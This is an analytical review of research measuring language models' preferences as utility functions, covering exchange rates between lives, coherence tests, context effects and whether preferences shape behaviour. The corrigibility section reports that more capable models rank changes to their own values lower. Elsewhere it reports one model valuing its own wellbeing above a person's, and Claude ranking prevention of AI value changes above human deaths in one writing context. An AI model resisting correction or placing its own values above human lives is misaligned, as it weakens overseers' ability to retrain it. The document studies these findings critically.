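The researchers tested the fitted utilities on randomly chosen pairs of outcomes not used for fitting. A prediction was correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. When GPT-4o was asked the same question repeatedly, on average 90.3% of its answers favoured the same outcome. The random program scored 58.7% on this measure, because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.

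They also sampled triples of outcomes and looked for cycles. According to the paper's text, the share of cycles falls below 1% for the largest models. But GPT-4o's result is given as a logarithm, −1.61, and the paper's chart uses base 10, so its share is 10^−1.61, or about 2.5%. Another large model may have had a share below 1%, but GPT-4o had the highest score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU of the 21 models whose utilities the paper compares with one another.

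The figure for random answers is also odd, because its logarithm of −0.484 corresponds to 33%, whereas random choices should produce cycles in 25% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues do not explain how they sampled the triples or treated ties, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but GPT-4o clearly produced far fewer cycles than random answers would. Even so, if 2.5% of all possible triples formed cycles, that would be about half a million cycles. Some would be due to chance, since 20 answers can easily favour the wrong one of two nearly equal outcomes.

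A ranking could predict 92% of choices even if the chooser had only coarse preferences. For example, a chooser might sort the 500 outcomes into six equal tiers, from terrible to excellent, always pick the outcome from the higher tier, and toss a coin if both are in the same tier. Two random outcomes would share a tier about one time in six, and the ranking would be wrong about half of those pairs, so it could predict about 92% of all choices. On average, 93% of the chooser's answers to a question would favour the same outcome, and only 0.7% of triples would form cycles.

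GPT-4o's results could therefore come from a detailed but noisy ranking or from a coarse sorting into tiers. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar utilities would help distinguish these explanations. It would also help to check whether the fitted probabilities are calibrated, for example whether the model chooses the horse about 79% of the time when the formula predicts 79%. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration because it treats predictions of 51% and 99% alike.

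### Where might the ranking come from?

Mazeika and colleagues require only that coherent preferences be complete and transitive, so a system can have a utility function no matter how it produces its ranking. For example, a program could score each sentence by how pleasant its words are, add random noise, and pick the sentence with the higher score. It would fit the Thurstonian model perfectly, and it would rank the discovery of a new species above a government shutdown without representing what either event involves.

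A rule this simple can't explain all of GPT-4o's choices. Its preference between money and a car changed with the amount of money, although the wording stayed almost the same. The researchers also report that translating the prompts changed the utilities little, so the ranking does not depend on particular English words. But the choice in most random pairs doesn't depend on such details, and a general sense of what sounds good might predict many of the choices. The paper compares GPT-4o only with random answers, so it doesn't show how much a simple rule would fail to explain.

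The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models. They gave a model one outcome at a time and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility. The probe's utilities predicted small models' choices little better than chance, but for larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B, their accuracy came closer to that of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

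Large models' activations therefore contain information about the ranking even when there is no second option to compare. A probe can't show that a model uses this information to choose, so researchers would have to test that by altering the activations and seeing whether the model's choices changed as predicted. The probe would also succeed if the activations only recorded how pleasant each sentence was.

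More capable models also had more similar utilities, a pattern Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence. They measured it with cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two models' utilities are proportional. The models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals were also close together, in line with earlier reports that language models lean left. For comparison, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play various politicians. They list using models as stand-ins for people as a limitation of the study, and this limitation also applies to the simulated citizens whose preferences they later trained a model to match.

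The researchers suggest that the models' utilities converge because the models learned from much of the same text. This makes it harder to argue that the utilities are more than a product of training data. Yet the AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* presents the results as a challenge to the view that AI outputs merely reflect biases in the training data. The newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the researchers work. Coherence is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but a model could learn a coherent ranking from its training data, since most people writing on such topics would value a cure for cancer more than a kayak.

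### Do the utilities explain choices between lotteries?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires more than a ranking of sure outcomes, so the researchers added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were an ordinary outcome, then compared that utility with the lottery's expected utility, calculated from the fitted utilities of its prizes. The average gap shrank from nearly 1 for the weakest models to about 0.3 for the strongest. Fitted utilities mostly lie between −3 and 3, so a gap of 0.3 is fairly small but not negligible.

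Other lotteries left the probabilities unstated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by each one's chance of winning if a Democrat wins. More capable models again had smaller gaps between a lottery's utility and the weighted average for its outcomes. This test depends on a model's beliefs about the election as well as its preferences, and the researchers do not explain which probabilities they used for the average.

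Both tests assume that two scales agree. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities get their scale from choices between lotteries. Suppose a mug has utility 0 and a car has utility 1. If an agent is indifferent between a bicycle and a lottery with a 70% chance of the car and a 30% chance of the mug, the bicycle has utility 0.7. Thurstonian utilities get their scale from how much the agent's choices vary. Two outcomes are far apart if the agent nearly always picks the same one, and close together if it often switches.

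Suppose the same agent picks the bicycle over the mug 84% of the time and the car over the bicycle 84% of the time. If all three utilities have the same standard deviation, the two gaps are equal, so the bicycle's fitted utility is halfway between the other two:

| Option | Utility from lotteries | Utility from variation in choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Car | 1 | 1 |
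| Expected utility of an even chance of a car or a mug | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fitted utilities imply that the agent is indifferent between the bicycle and an even chance of the car or the mug. But the agent prefers the bicycle, since it would give up the bicycle only for at least a 70% chance of the car. The agent would therefore fail the researchers' test even though a single utility function explains its choices between lotteries.

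A large gap in this test therefore doesn't prove that a model violates the axioms. A small gap suggests that the two scales roughly agree, which the axioms don't require. But a simple rule could also produce a small gap. A model that rated every lottery midway between the lottery's best and worst prizes would score perfectly on 50–50 lotteries, and the researchers don't compare their results with such a rule.

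The distances between a model's utilities also become harder to measure as the model becomes more decisive. If a model always chose the outcome it preferred, its choices would show which of two outcomes had the higher utility, but not by how much. GPT-4o is close to this on many pairs, and some of its remaining variation comes from answering "A" whichever outcome is listed first. The distances between its fitted utilities may therefore partly reflect how often its bias towards one position outweighs its preference.

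### Means, ends and delays

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out and leaves the company. If a promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2.

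The utilities of more capable models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. They take this as evidence that the models value hard work partly for its results. But the pleasantness rule could produce the same findings. "Works hard" sounds better than "does not work", and "is promoted" sounds better than "burns out", so the rule's scores would also fit the realistic probabilities better than the unrealistic ones.

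In another experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely matched hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a payment falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. People often discount this way too. The researchers interpret GPT-4o's pattern as a sign that models give considerable weight to the future.

Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent divides each payment by 1 plus 0.1 for every month of delay:

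| Choice | Value of $100, paid first | Value of $120, paid three months later | Preferred payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment is due now | $100 | $92 | $100 |
| First payment is due in 24 months | $29 | $32 | $120 |

If the agent makes the second choice and waits 24 months, it will face the first choice and change its mind, although it has learned nothing new. An agent that discounted payments by the same percentage for each month of delay would not change its mind. The hyperbolic pattern also fitted more capable models better, so by this standard models didn't become more coherent as they became more capable. One utility function could still explain all the choices that a hyperbolic discounter makes at a single time.

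### Does coherence increase, or does measurement improve?

"Scale" in the paper's charts is a model's score on MMLU, which is not the same as its size. These are the correlations between that score and several of the measures:

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Average share of answers that favour the same outcome | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities | 0.76 |
| Logarithm of the share of cycles | −0.79 |
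| Gap between a lottery's utility and its expected utility, stated probabilities | −0.87 |
| The same gap, unstated probabilities | −0.68 |
| Error in the test of means and ends | −0.56 |

More capable models clearly give answers that fit a utility function better, but this could happen even if their underlying preferences were no more coherent. MMLU and the preference test both require a model to match a letter to an option, so a small model that often makes mistakes at this will get a low MMLU score and give inconsistent answers about its preferences.

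Suppose a small model has the same ranking of outcomes as a large one but answers at random 80% of the time. It will pick the outcome it ranks higher in 60% of its answers. With only 20 answers per pair, it will sometimes pick the lower-ranked outcome more often by chance. Someone who knew its ranking could therefore predict which outcome it picks more often for only about 81% of pairs, counting ties as half right. Its preferences would appear much less coherent than the large model's, even though the rankings are the same.

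Random errors would also make small models' utilities less similar to one another, which could explain part of the convergence. The researchers report a correlation of −0.98 between MMLU score and how much utilities differ among models with similar scores. But they calculated each point from a model and its four nearest neighbours in MMLU score, so neighbouring points share most of their data. This smooths the trend and makes it look stronger.

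The probes can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers trained them on the same choices. If a small model's answers were mostly random errors, a probe would have little to learn from them. A fairer comparison would first estimate how reliable each model's answers are, and then measure how much of the reliable part a single ranking explains.

### How many lives does one life equal?

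The paper's most striking results are its exchange rates, which compare how much a model values different people. The researchers took various quantities N of a good X, such as lives in a particular country, and fitted a utility to each quantity. They then fitted a curve to those utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The numbers a and b can differ for each good. On this curve, each tenfold increase in N adds the same amount of utility, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. The researchers left out goods whose utilities did not fit the curve well.

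An exchange rate is the amount of one good that has the same utility as one unit of another. Suppose the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b, where a is 0.5 for both Japanese and US lives and b is 1.15 higher for Japanese lives. One Japanese life then has the same utility as N US lives when 0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15, so N is about 10.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten US lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that a model may deny having such preferences when asked directly. The Center for AI Safety's later *AI Values Dashboard* also reports clear differences in which people, companies and countries AI systems favour.

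Within the range of quantities tested, these rates don't depend on the scale of the fitted utilities, because they depend only on which quantities have equal utility. But they are very sensitive to errors in the curves. If the gap between the two curves in the example were half as large, the rate would fall from 10 to about 3. If instead both slopes were half as steep, the rate would rise to 100. A high rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that its preferences depend little on the number of lives.

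Some of the rates also go far beyond the quantities tested. The chart of GPT-4o's rates for the wellbeing of specific individuals spans eight powers of ten, but the paper's plot of the underlying utilities runs only from about a tenth of a year of healthy life to about ten years, a hundredfold range. Any rate above about 100 to 1 therefore assumes that the curve still holds for amounts GPT-4o was not tested on.

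The researchers acknowledge that the prompt doesn't specify a baseline, meaning what the world is like apart from the outcome described, so each model has to assume its own. A model that assumed cancer had already been cured might assign little utility to "cancer has been cured". They found little sign of distortion in practice, but say that a shared baseline would make comparisons between models more reliable. The same problem could affect exchange rates within a single model, because a report that people in some country have been saved also implies that they were in danger, and a model may assign that danger a lower probability for one country than for another.

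Their other reservation is that moral rules, such as refusing on principle to trade one person's life for another's, would require infinite values to represent. Ordinary utilities can't express such rules, but a forced choice makes the model pick an option anyway, and the fitting program turns the answer into a finite utility.

### Do larger models resist changes to their values?

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, including changes to its own values. To measure this, the researchers took pairs of outcomes and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference had reversed. A reversal's severity is the current difference between the two outcomes' utilities. The researchers then fitted new utilities to a set containing both the original outcomes and the reversals. The corrigibility score is the correlation between a reversal's severity and its utility, so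 a negative score means the model tends to rank larger reversals lower.

More capable models had lower scores, down to about −0.6, and their correlation with MMLU was −0.64. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models are less inclined to accept substantial changes to their values, but add that the results don't show models actively resisting such changes.

A low score may not mean that a model is unwilling to change. If a model ranks a fall in global poverty far above receiving a kayak, the reversal describes a future AI that would rather have the kayak. A corrigible assistant could reasonably consider that a bad future and still let its developers retrain it. The score also doesn't separate changes that the developers chose from changes caused by an accident or an attacker. And because random errors push any correlation towards zero, weaker models could score higher because their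 answers are less reliable.

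## Do fitted utilities survive changes of wording, context and intensity?

A fitted utility summarises the choices a model makes when asked in one particular way. If it describes a lasting property of the model, an outcome's utility should stay roughly the same when a researcher rewords the question or places it inside a different task, and it should rise when the researcher makes the outcome better.

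### Translations, typing errors and software logs

Mazeika and colleagues checked the stability of their utilities on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They changed the prompts in five ways and fitted the utilities again each time:

- translating the questions and outcomes from English into six other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian
- changing capital letters, punctuation and spacing, or adding typing errors
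- rephrasing the question
- relabelling the options, for example as "Red" and "Blue" or as "1" and "2"
- placing the question after a long software task, with code and a bug report

They report high correlations between the versions in every case. They also followed the utilities of seven outcomes through ten stages of a software log and found almost no drift. Changing the temperature made even less difference, with correlations above 0.99.

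High correlations are good evidence that the broad order of the outcomes is stable, but important differences can remain. When the same researchers had a model play various politicians, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98. Two distinct characters with similar politics can therefore be almost indistinguishable on this measure.

Exchange rates can also change a lot while the correlation between two sets of utilities stays high. Suppose each set has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.98. The utility of a single outcome then typically differs between the sets by √(2 × (1 − 0.98)) = 0.2, and the gap between two outcomes by about 0.28. A change of 0.28 is far too small to move a kayak above a cure for cancer. But if the utility of N lives rises as 0.5 × ln(N), the same change in the gap between two groups multiplies the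 exchange rate between their lives by e^(0.28/0.5), or about 1.8.

### What averaging does to position bias

Mazeika and colleagues found that on pairs where neither outcome clearly won, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders removes this position bias from the ranking but not from the distances between utilities. Suppose a chooser prefers x to y by an amount d, has a bias of 2 towards whichever option comes first, and makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. It picks x with probability Φ(d + 2) when x comes first and Φ(d − 2) when x is second.

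| True gap d | Picks x, no bias | Picks x when first | Picks x when second | Average of both orders | Gap inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% | 7% | 53% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 84% | 99.9% | 16% | 58% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 98% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |

The preferred outcome always gets more than 50%, so the order is right. But the bias shrinks small gaps much more than large ones. The true gap in the last row is four times the true gap in the first row, while the inferred gap is about nine times the inferred gap in the first row. Position bias became rarer in more capable models, so it distorts some models' utilities more than others.

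### Making one feature stronger or weaker

All of these checks keep the outcomes the same, but *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) changed them. For each outcome taken from Mazeika and colleagues' list, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions by varying one feature, such as the depth of a recession. GPT-5.5 then checked the resulting seven-step ladders, and 100 of 146 passed.

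The researchers compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, using 20 forced choices per pair, half in each order. Each combination of a ladder and an unrelated statement gives a curve of seven win rates. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the steps get better.

When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Yet only 59.5% of the curves passed, averaged over 16 model setups. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. They argue that a reversal reveals a cycle in which the model prefers the better version to the original, the original to the outside statement, and the outside statement to the better version.

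Many failing curves contain no such cycle, because a cycle requires the win rate to cross 50% on its way down. If the win rate falls from 90% to 80%, the model still prefers both versions to the outside statement. A chooser that fits the Thurstonian model perfectly can also fail the test, because the formula divides the gap in mean utility by the combined standard deviation. A gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a win rate of 84%, while a larger gap of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 2 gives only 73%.

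Chance alone can produce failures too. Take a chooser whose true win rates never fall, and let it answer independently 20 times at each step. The number of wins varies by chance, and the curve passes only if all seven numbers come out in order. The binomial distribution gives these results:

| True chance of winning at steps 1 to 7 | Share of curves that pass |
|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 5%, 50%, 95%, 100%, 100% | Over 99% |
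| 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90% | 40% |
| 99% at every step | 31% |
| 95% at every step | 2% |

The second row is Ajayi and colleagues' own example of a curve that passes. A chooser with exactly these chances would fail 60% of the time. For instance, the expected wins at the fifth and sixth steps are 13 and 15 out of 20, but about one time in five the fifth step will get more wins than the sixth. The last two rows describe a chooser that finds the outside statement much worse than every version and picks it only by occasional mistake. Even one mistake in 100 answers makes most of its curves fail.

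The models were probably less noisy than the second row suggests. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, and they report that most win rates were close to 0% or 100%. They argue that this shows the failures are real. But the table shows that even very rare slips can cause failures, and the share of passing curves doesn't show whether a failure came from a slip or a lasting reversal. The paper describes a simulation that could distinguish the two but reports no results from it.

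The test can also be too easy, because ties count as passes. A model that always answers "A" has a win rate of 50% at every step and gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average win rate hardly changed from the worst version to the best. It ranked the versions correctly in 98% of direct comparisons, so it could tell them apart, but the changes were rarely large enough to alter its choice between a version and an unrelated statement.

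Other results from the same experiment show that the models' choices followed the broad order of the steps, so the doubt concerns the order of neighbouring steps. Knowing the step number helped predict held-out choices for 95% of the combinations of model and ladder, and most curves were close to a steady rise or fall.

Size did not predict the scores. Llama 3.1 8B passed on 60.0% of curves, more than the full-sized GPT-5.4 did with or without reasoning:

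| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning greatly raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and lowered GLM's score. The overall average is 59.5%, or 62.8% without the version of GLM-4.5 that was trained only to predict text and scored 10.1%.

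The score depends on noise as well as order, so these comparisons don't establish whether larger models have more coherent preferences. They are evidence against the claim that coherence rises with size on every measure.

Some reversals may be reasonable, because a model could sensibly rank a "better" version lower if it also changes something else that matters. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended feature, but its verdict was inconclusive for 115 of the 146 original ladders, and the researchers did not exclude ladders for that reason. At most nine of the final 100 passed this check outright. The results by topic are weaker still. Models with reasoning passed on 89% of curves about life and species, which come from four ladders, and on 43% of curves about religion, which come from one.

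### The same choice inside a writing task

People rarely ask a model to choose between two states of the world with no further context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) placed such choices inside four writing tasks: a news article, a school essay, a video blog script and a Reddit post. A fifth, neutral version gave only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. Two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

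In one experiment, models chose which of two countries has, for example, better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, the pattern of choices differed significantly between two contexts in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the question had a significant effect in 3 of 30 comparisons, and changing the temperature did in 8 of 150, which is about what chance alone would produce at the 5% threshold used. The effects of context were consistent in direction. All five models favoured poorer countries more in the video script, and richer countries more in the neutral version, than on average.

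The other experiment fitted Thurstonian utilities to 50 outcomes, separately for each context. The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. The order within a topic was less stable, especially for human lives, where the average correlation was 0.88. Many of those outcomes differ only in the region where a person lives, so their utilities are probably close together and a small shift can reorder them.

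To measure exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. They then compared the largest ratio across the five contexts with the smallest:

| Model | Largest ratio ÷ smallest, median pair of outcomes | Same figure, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 20.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 | 5.40 |
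| Qwen3-30B | 2.33 | 21.64 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 36.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 25.41 |

The average of the medians is 2.47. Claude, the most capable model of the five, was the most sensitive to context. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

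The factor of 2.47 overstates the typical change because it compares the two most different contexts out of five. The average change between two contexts was a factor of 1.55 for the median pair. Some of the spread could also be chance. If each of the five estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, chance alone would make the largest about 2.5 times the smallest. The controls for rewording and temperature used country choices, so they don't show how much of the spread in exchange rates is due to chance.

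The ratios are also sensitive to the zero point. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 0.2 and 1.0, a ratio of 1 to 5. If the estimate for "no change" moves up by 0.1, the utilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and the ratio becomes 1 to 9. The ratio can change enormously when an outcome is close to "no change", which may explain much of the last column. The exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues are a different measure, because they compare quantities with equal utility. But both measures depend on exact distances between utilities, and the evidence that these distances are stable is much weaker than the evidence that the broad order is stable.

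A model's choices may depend on who asks as well as on the task. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing. They say the card reports that, on a narrow set of questions about AI welfare, the model's choices shifted substantially with who asked and how.

### Adding a neutral answer

The answers a prompt allows can also change the result. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, retested the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked it to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, for every pair among 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer every time.

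Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the forced choice creates the apparent preference. But GPT-4o may have a slight preference that it reports only when it has to choose. Training could also have taught it to give the neutral answer to questions about nationality, whatever its other choices imply. Results from the two scales alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Comparing unequal numbers of lives would be a better test. If GPT-4o values all lives equally and prefers saving more of them, it should choose to save ten Americans over one Japanese person even when it can answer "No preference". If its exchange rate really is ten American lives to one Japanese life, it should be close to indifferent. Khan and colleagues compared only one life with one life and averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, so they did not directly test the exchange rate.

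Their other experiments show that answer format affects responses on other topics too. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often changed the models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

The number of options can matter too. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, gave models 1,079 moral dilemmas with up to six possible actions, each based on a different moral value. GPT-4o rarely chose the action based on sanctity from several options, but it often agreed to that action when it was offered alone. A person can approve of an action and still prefer another, so such results may be consistent, although the researchers call them inconsistent. More puzzlingly,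 Llama 3 70B often chose the action based on authority from a longer list but rejected it when it was offered alone. This could still be coherent if the model ranked doing nothing above every action on the list, but then it should also have rejected the other actions when offered alone.

### Two ways to ask for a price

Prices allow a more exact test because they put every answer on the same scale. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a short description of a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels. The models then estimated that person's preferences, not their own. In some prompts, the model stated the most the person would pay for one item. In others, the model saw two items with their prices and stated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

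Suppose a model's estimates of the most a traveller would pay are $300 for hotel A and $380 for hotel B. A costs $250 and B costs $290, so the traveller would gain $50 from A and $90 from B. B could therefore cost $40 more before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the model's direct estimate of that price increase is $70, no pair of dollar values for the hotels fits all three estimates.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times in separate sessions and tested whether the average answers could fit one utility function. This method separates lasting disagreement from random variation, which the seven-step curves do not. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each answered nine groups of questions. The average answers failed the test in four groups for Qwen and in all nine for each of the other models.

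After the researchers fitted the best possible dollar values, the remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Models clearly favoured opposite offers under the two ways of asking in 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model. In those cases, a booking assistant that relied on these answers would recommend a different hotel or flight depending on how its designer had phrased the question.

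The test assumes that an item's price simply subtracts from its value. That assumption could fail even for a coherent chooser on a tight budget, because an extra $100 matters more when little money is left. Budgets probably don't explain the main result, though, since the apartments cost about four times as much as the hotels and had much smaller errors relative to price. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people may be just as inconsistent.

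### When is it incoherent to answer differently?

A single utility function can't fit choices that change with the context, unless the context changes the outcomes or the chooser. The writing tasks may change both. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would choose, and one drafting a school essay may choose what a teacher would approve of. Trhlik and colleagues argue that their contexts, unlike an assigned character, don't change who the model should act as. Yet they describe the video script as requiring the model to speak as the user. They leave open whether the contexts change the model's preferences or only its guesses about what the user expects.

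On the second reading, the models could be perfectly coherent. A ghostwriter who praises low taxes for one client and high taxes for another has not contradicted herself. But if every context may have its own utility function, hardly any pattern of choices counts as incoherent, and a utility function fitted in one context predicts nothing about choices in the next. Using the neutral prompt doesn't solve this problem, because it is also a context, and its rankings differed the most from the others after Reddit's.

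An assistant's answers should be consistent when they serve the same person, concern the same outcomes and rest on the same information, because inconsistency in such cases can create a money pump. Suppose an assistant manages a charity's money. While drafting a news article, it trades a clinic for a school. Then, while drafting a Reddit post, it trades the school and $1,000 for the clinic. The charity has its clinic back but is $1,000 poorer, even though each choice suited the style of the text. If the two choices had served different clients with different aims, nobody would have lost money to an inconsistency.

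By this standard, Ford and colleagues' results are the clearest case of incoherence, because every prompt in a group described the same person and the same items. Changes caused by reversing a list of answers are also hard to defend, since the order carries no information about the question. The shifts between writing tasks are ambiguous, but a researcher could resolve much of this by keeping the tasks and asking in each one what the same described person would choose. If the utilities still changed, guesses about different authors could not explain it.

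## Do measured preferences and probabilities guide what models do?

A ranking of outcomes can fit a model's answers without affecting anything else the model does. Research on this topic involves three separate claims:

- Ranking: a single order of outcomes fits the model's answers.
- Prediction: the same order predicts what the model chooses or recommends in other tasks.
- Motivation: the model acts differently because an outcome ranks high, for example by working harder to bring it about.

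If a model consistently prefers saving elephants to saving cockroaches, that ranking may predict which of two wildlife charities it recommends to a donor. But the model wouldn't necessarily write a better grant application for an elephant charity than for a cockroach charity. Similarly, a film critic's ranking predicts which films she recommends, even if she does nothing to get such films made.

Andrews points out that a model could have coherent probabilities and rational preferences and still fail to combine them when it makes a decision.

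### Does the ranking predict other answers?

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The researchers then measured how often each model named the option with its highest fitted utility. This share was 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and over 60% for the largest models, and it had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU score. They conclude that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

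Whether 60% is a high score depends on the number of options. A model picking at random would name its top option 50% of the time with two options and 10% of the time with ten. Random picking is also a weak comparison, because some paintings are much more famous than others. If fame shaped both the forced choices and the free answers, a model could score well by naming the best-known painting each time. Still, a model that follows its utilities might often name a close second, so a score below 100% doesn't show that the utilities don't affect its answers.

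The task also closely resembles the one used to measure the utilities. In both, the model picks the outcome it favours, and the choice has no consequences. The main difference is that the model writes a name instead of "A" or "B". The result is therefore evidence that the utilities predict answers in another format, but it is weak evidence about motivation.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five models from two companies, without naming them. To measure each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, they had it choose one recipient from every pair, 2,556 pairs in all. In separate sessions, they asked the model which of two recipients a user should give to. The rank correlation between preferences and advice was 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the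 recipients, the correlation with their preferences was 0.80 to 0.91.

A strong correlation is unsurprising, because asking which recipient a model prefers is almost the same as asking which one deserves a donation. Models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences. The result still matters to donors, because their money may go to the recipient the model ranks highest.

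Refusing a request is less similar to answering the original questions. The researchers repeated each request for donation advice up to 100 times until the model answered. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

Controversy could explain both the low rankings and the refusals, because a model trained to stay neutral about controversial organisations might rank them low and also refuse to recommend them. The models' stated reasons for refusing fit this explanation. Three of the five models cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 1% to 2% for the most-preferred quarter. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't show that preferences cause the behaviour.

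### Does a preferred reward improve the work?

A test of motivation should keep the task the same and change only what success would achieve. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran such a test on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four areas. Three areas covered saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth covered political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

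Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The researchers created 8,400 pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided the winner. The researchers excluded ties.

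They used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

| Version tested | Compared with | Comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the reward | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome as the reward | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

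A preferred reward made no clear difference to the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a request for effort clearly improved it in 25. The effect of the request was smallest for translation, where work produced with it won 61.8% of comparisons, and largest for essays, where such work won 84.0%.

The interval for preferred rewards does not rule out a small effect. If judged quality varies as in the Thurstonian model, with equal spread in every comparison, a win rate of 53.6% implies about an eighth of the quality difference that a win rate of 76.8% implies. Preferred rewards could therefore improve the work slightly, but probably by much less than asking for effort does.

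Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough to improve the models' essays. Win rates did not rise with the gap in utility between the two rewards. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated reward. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

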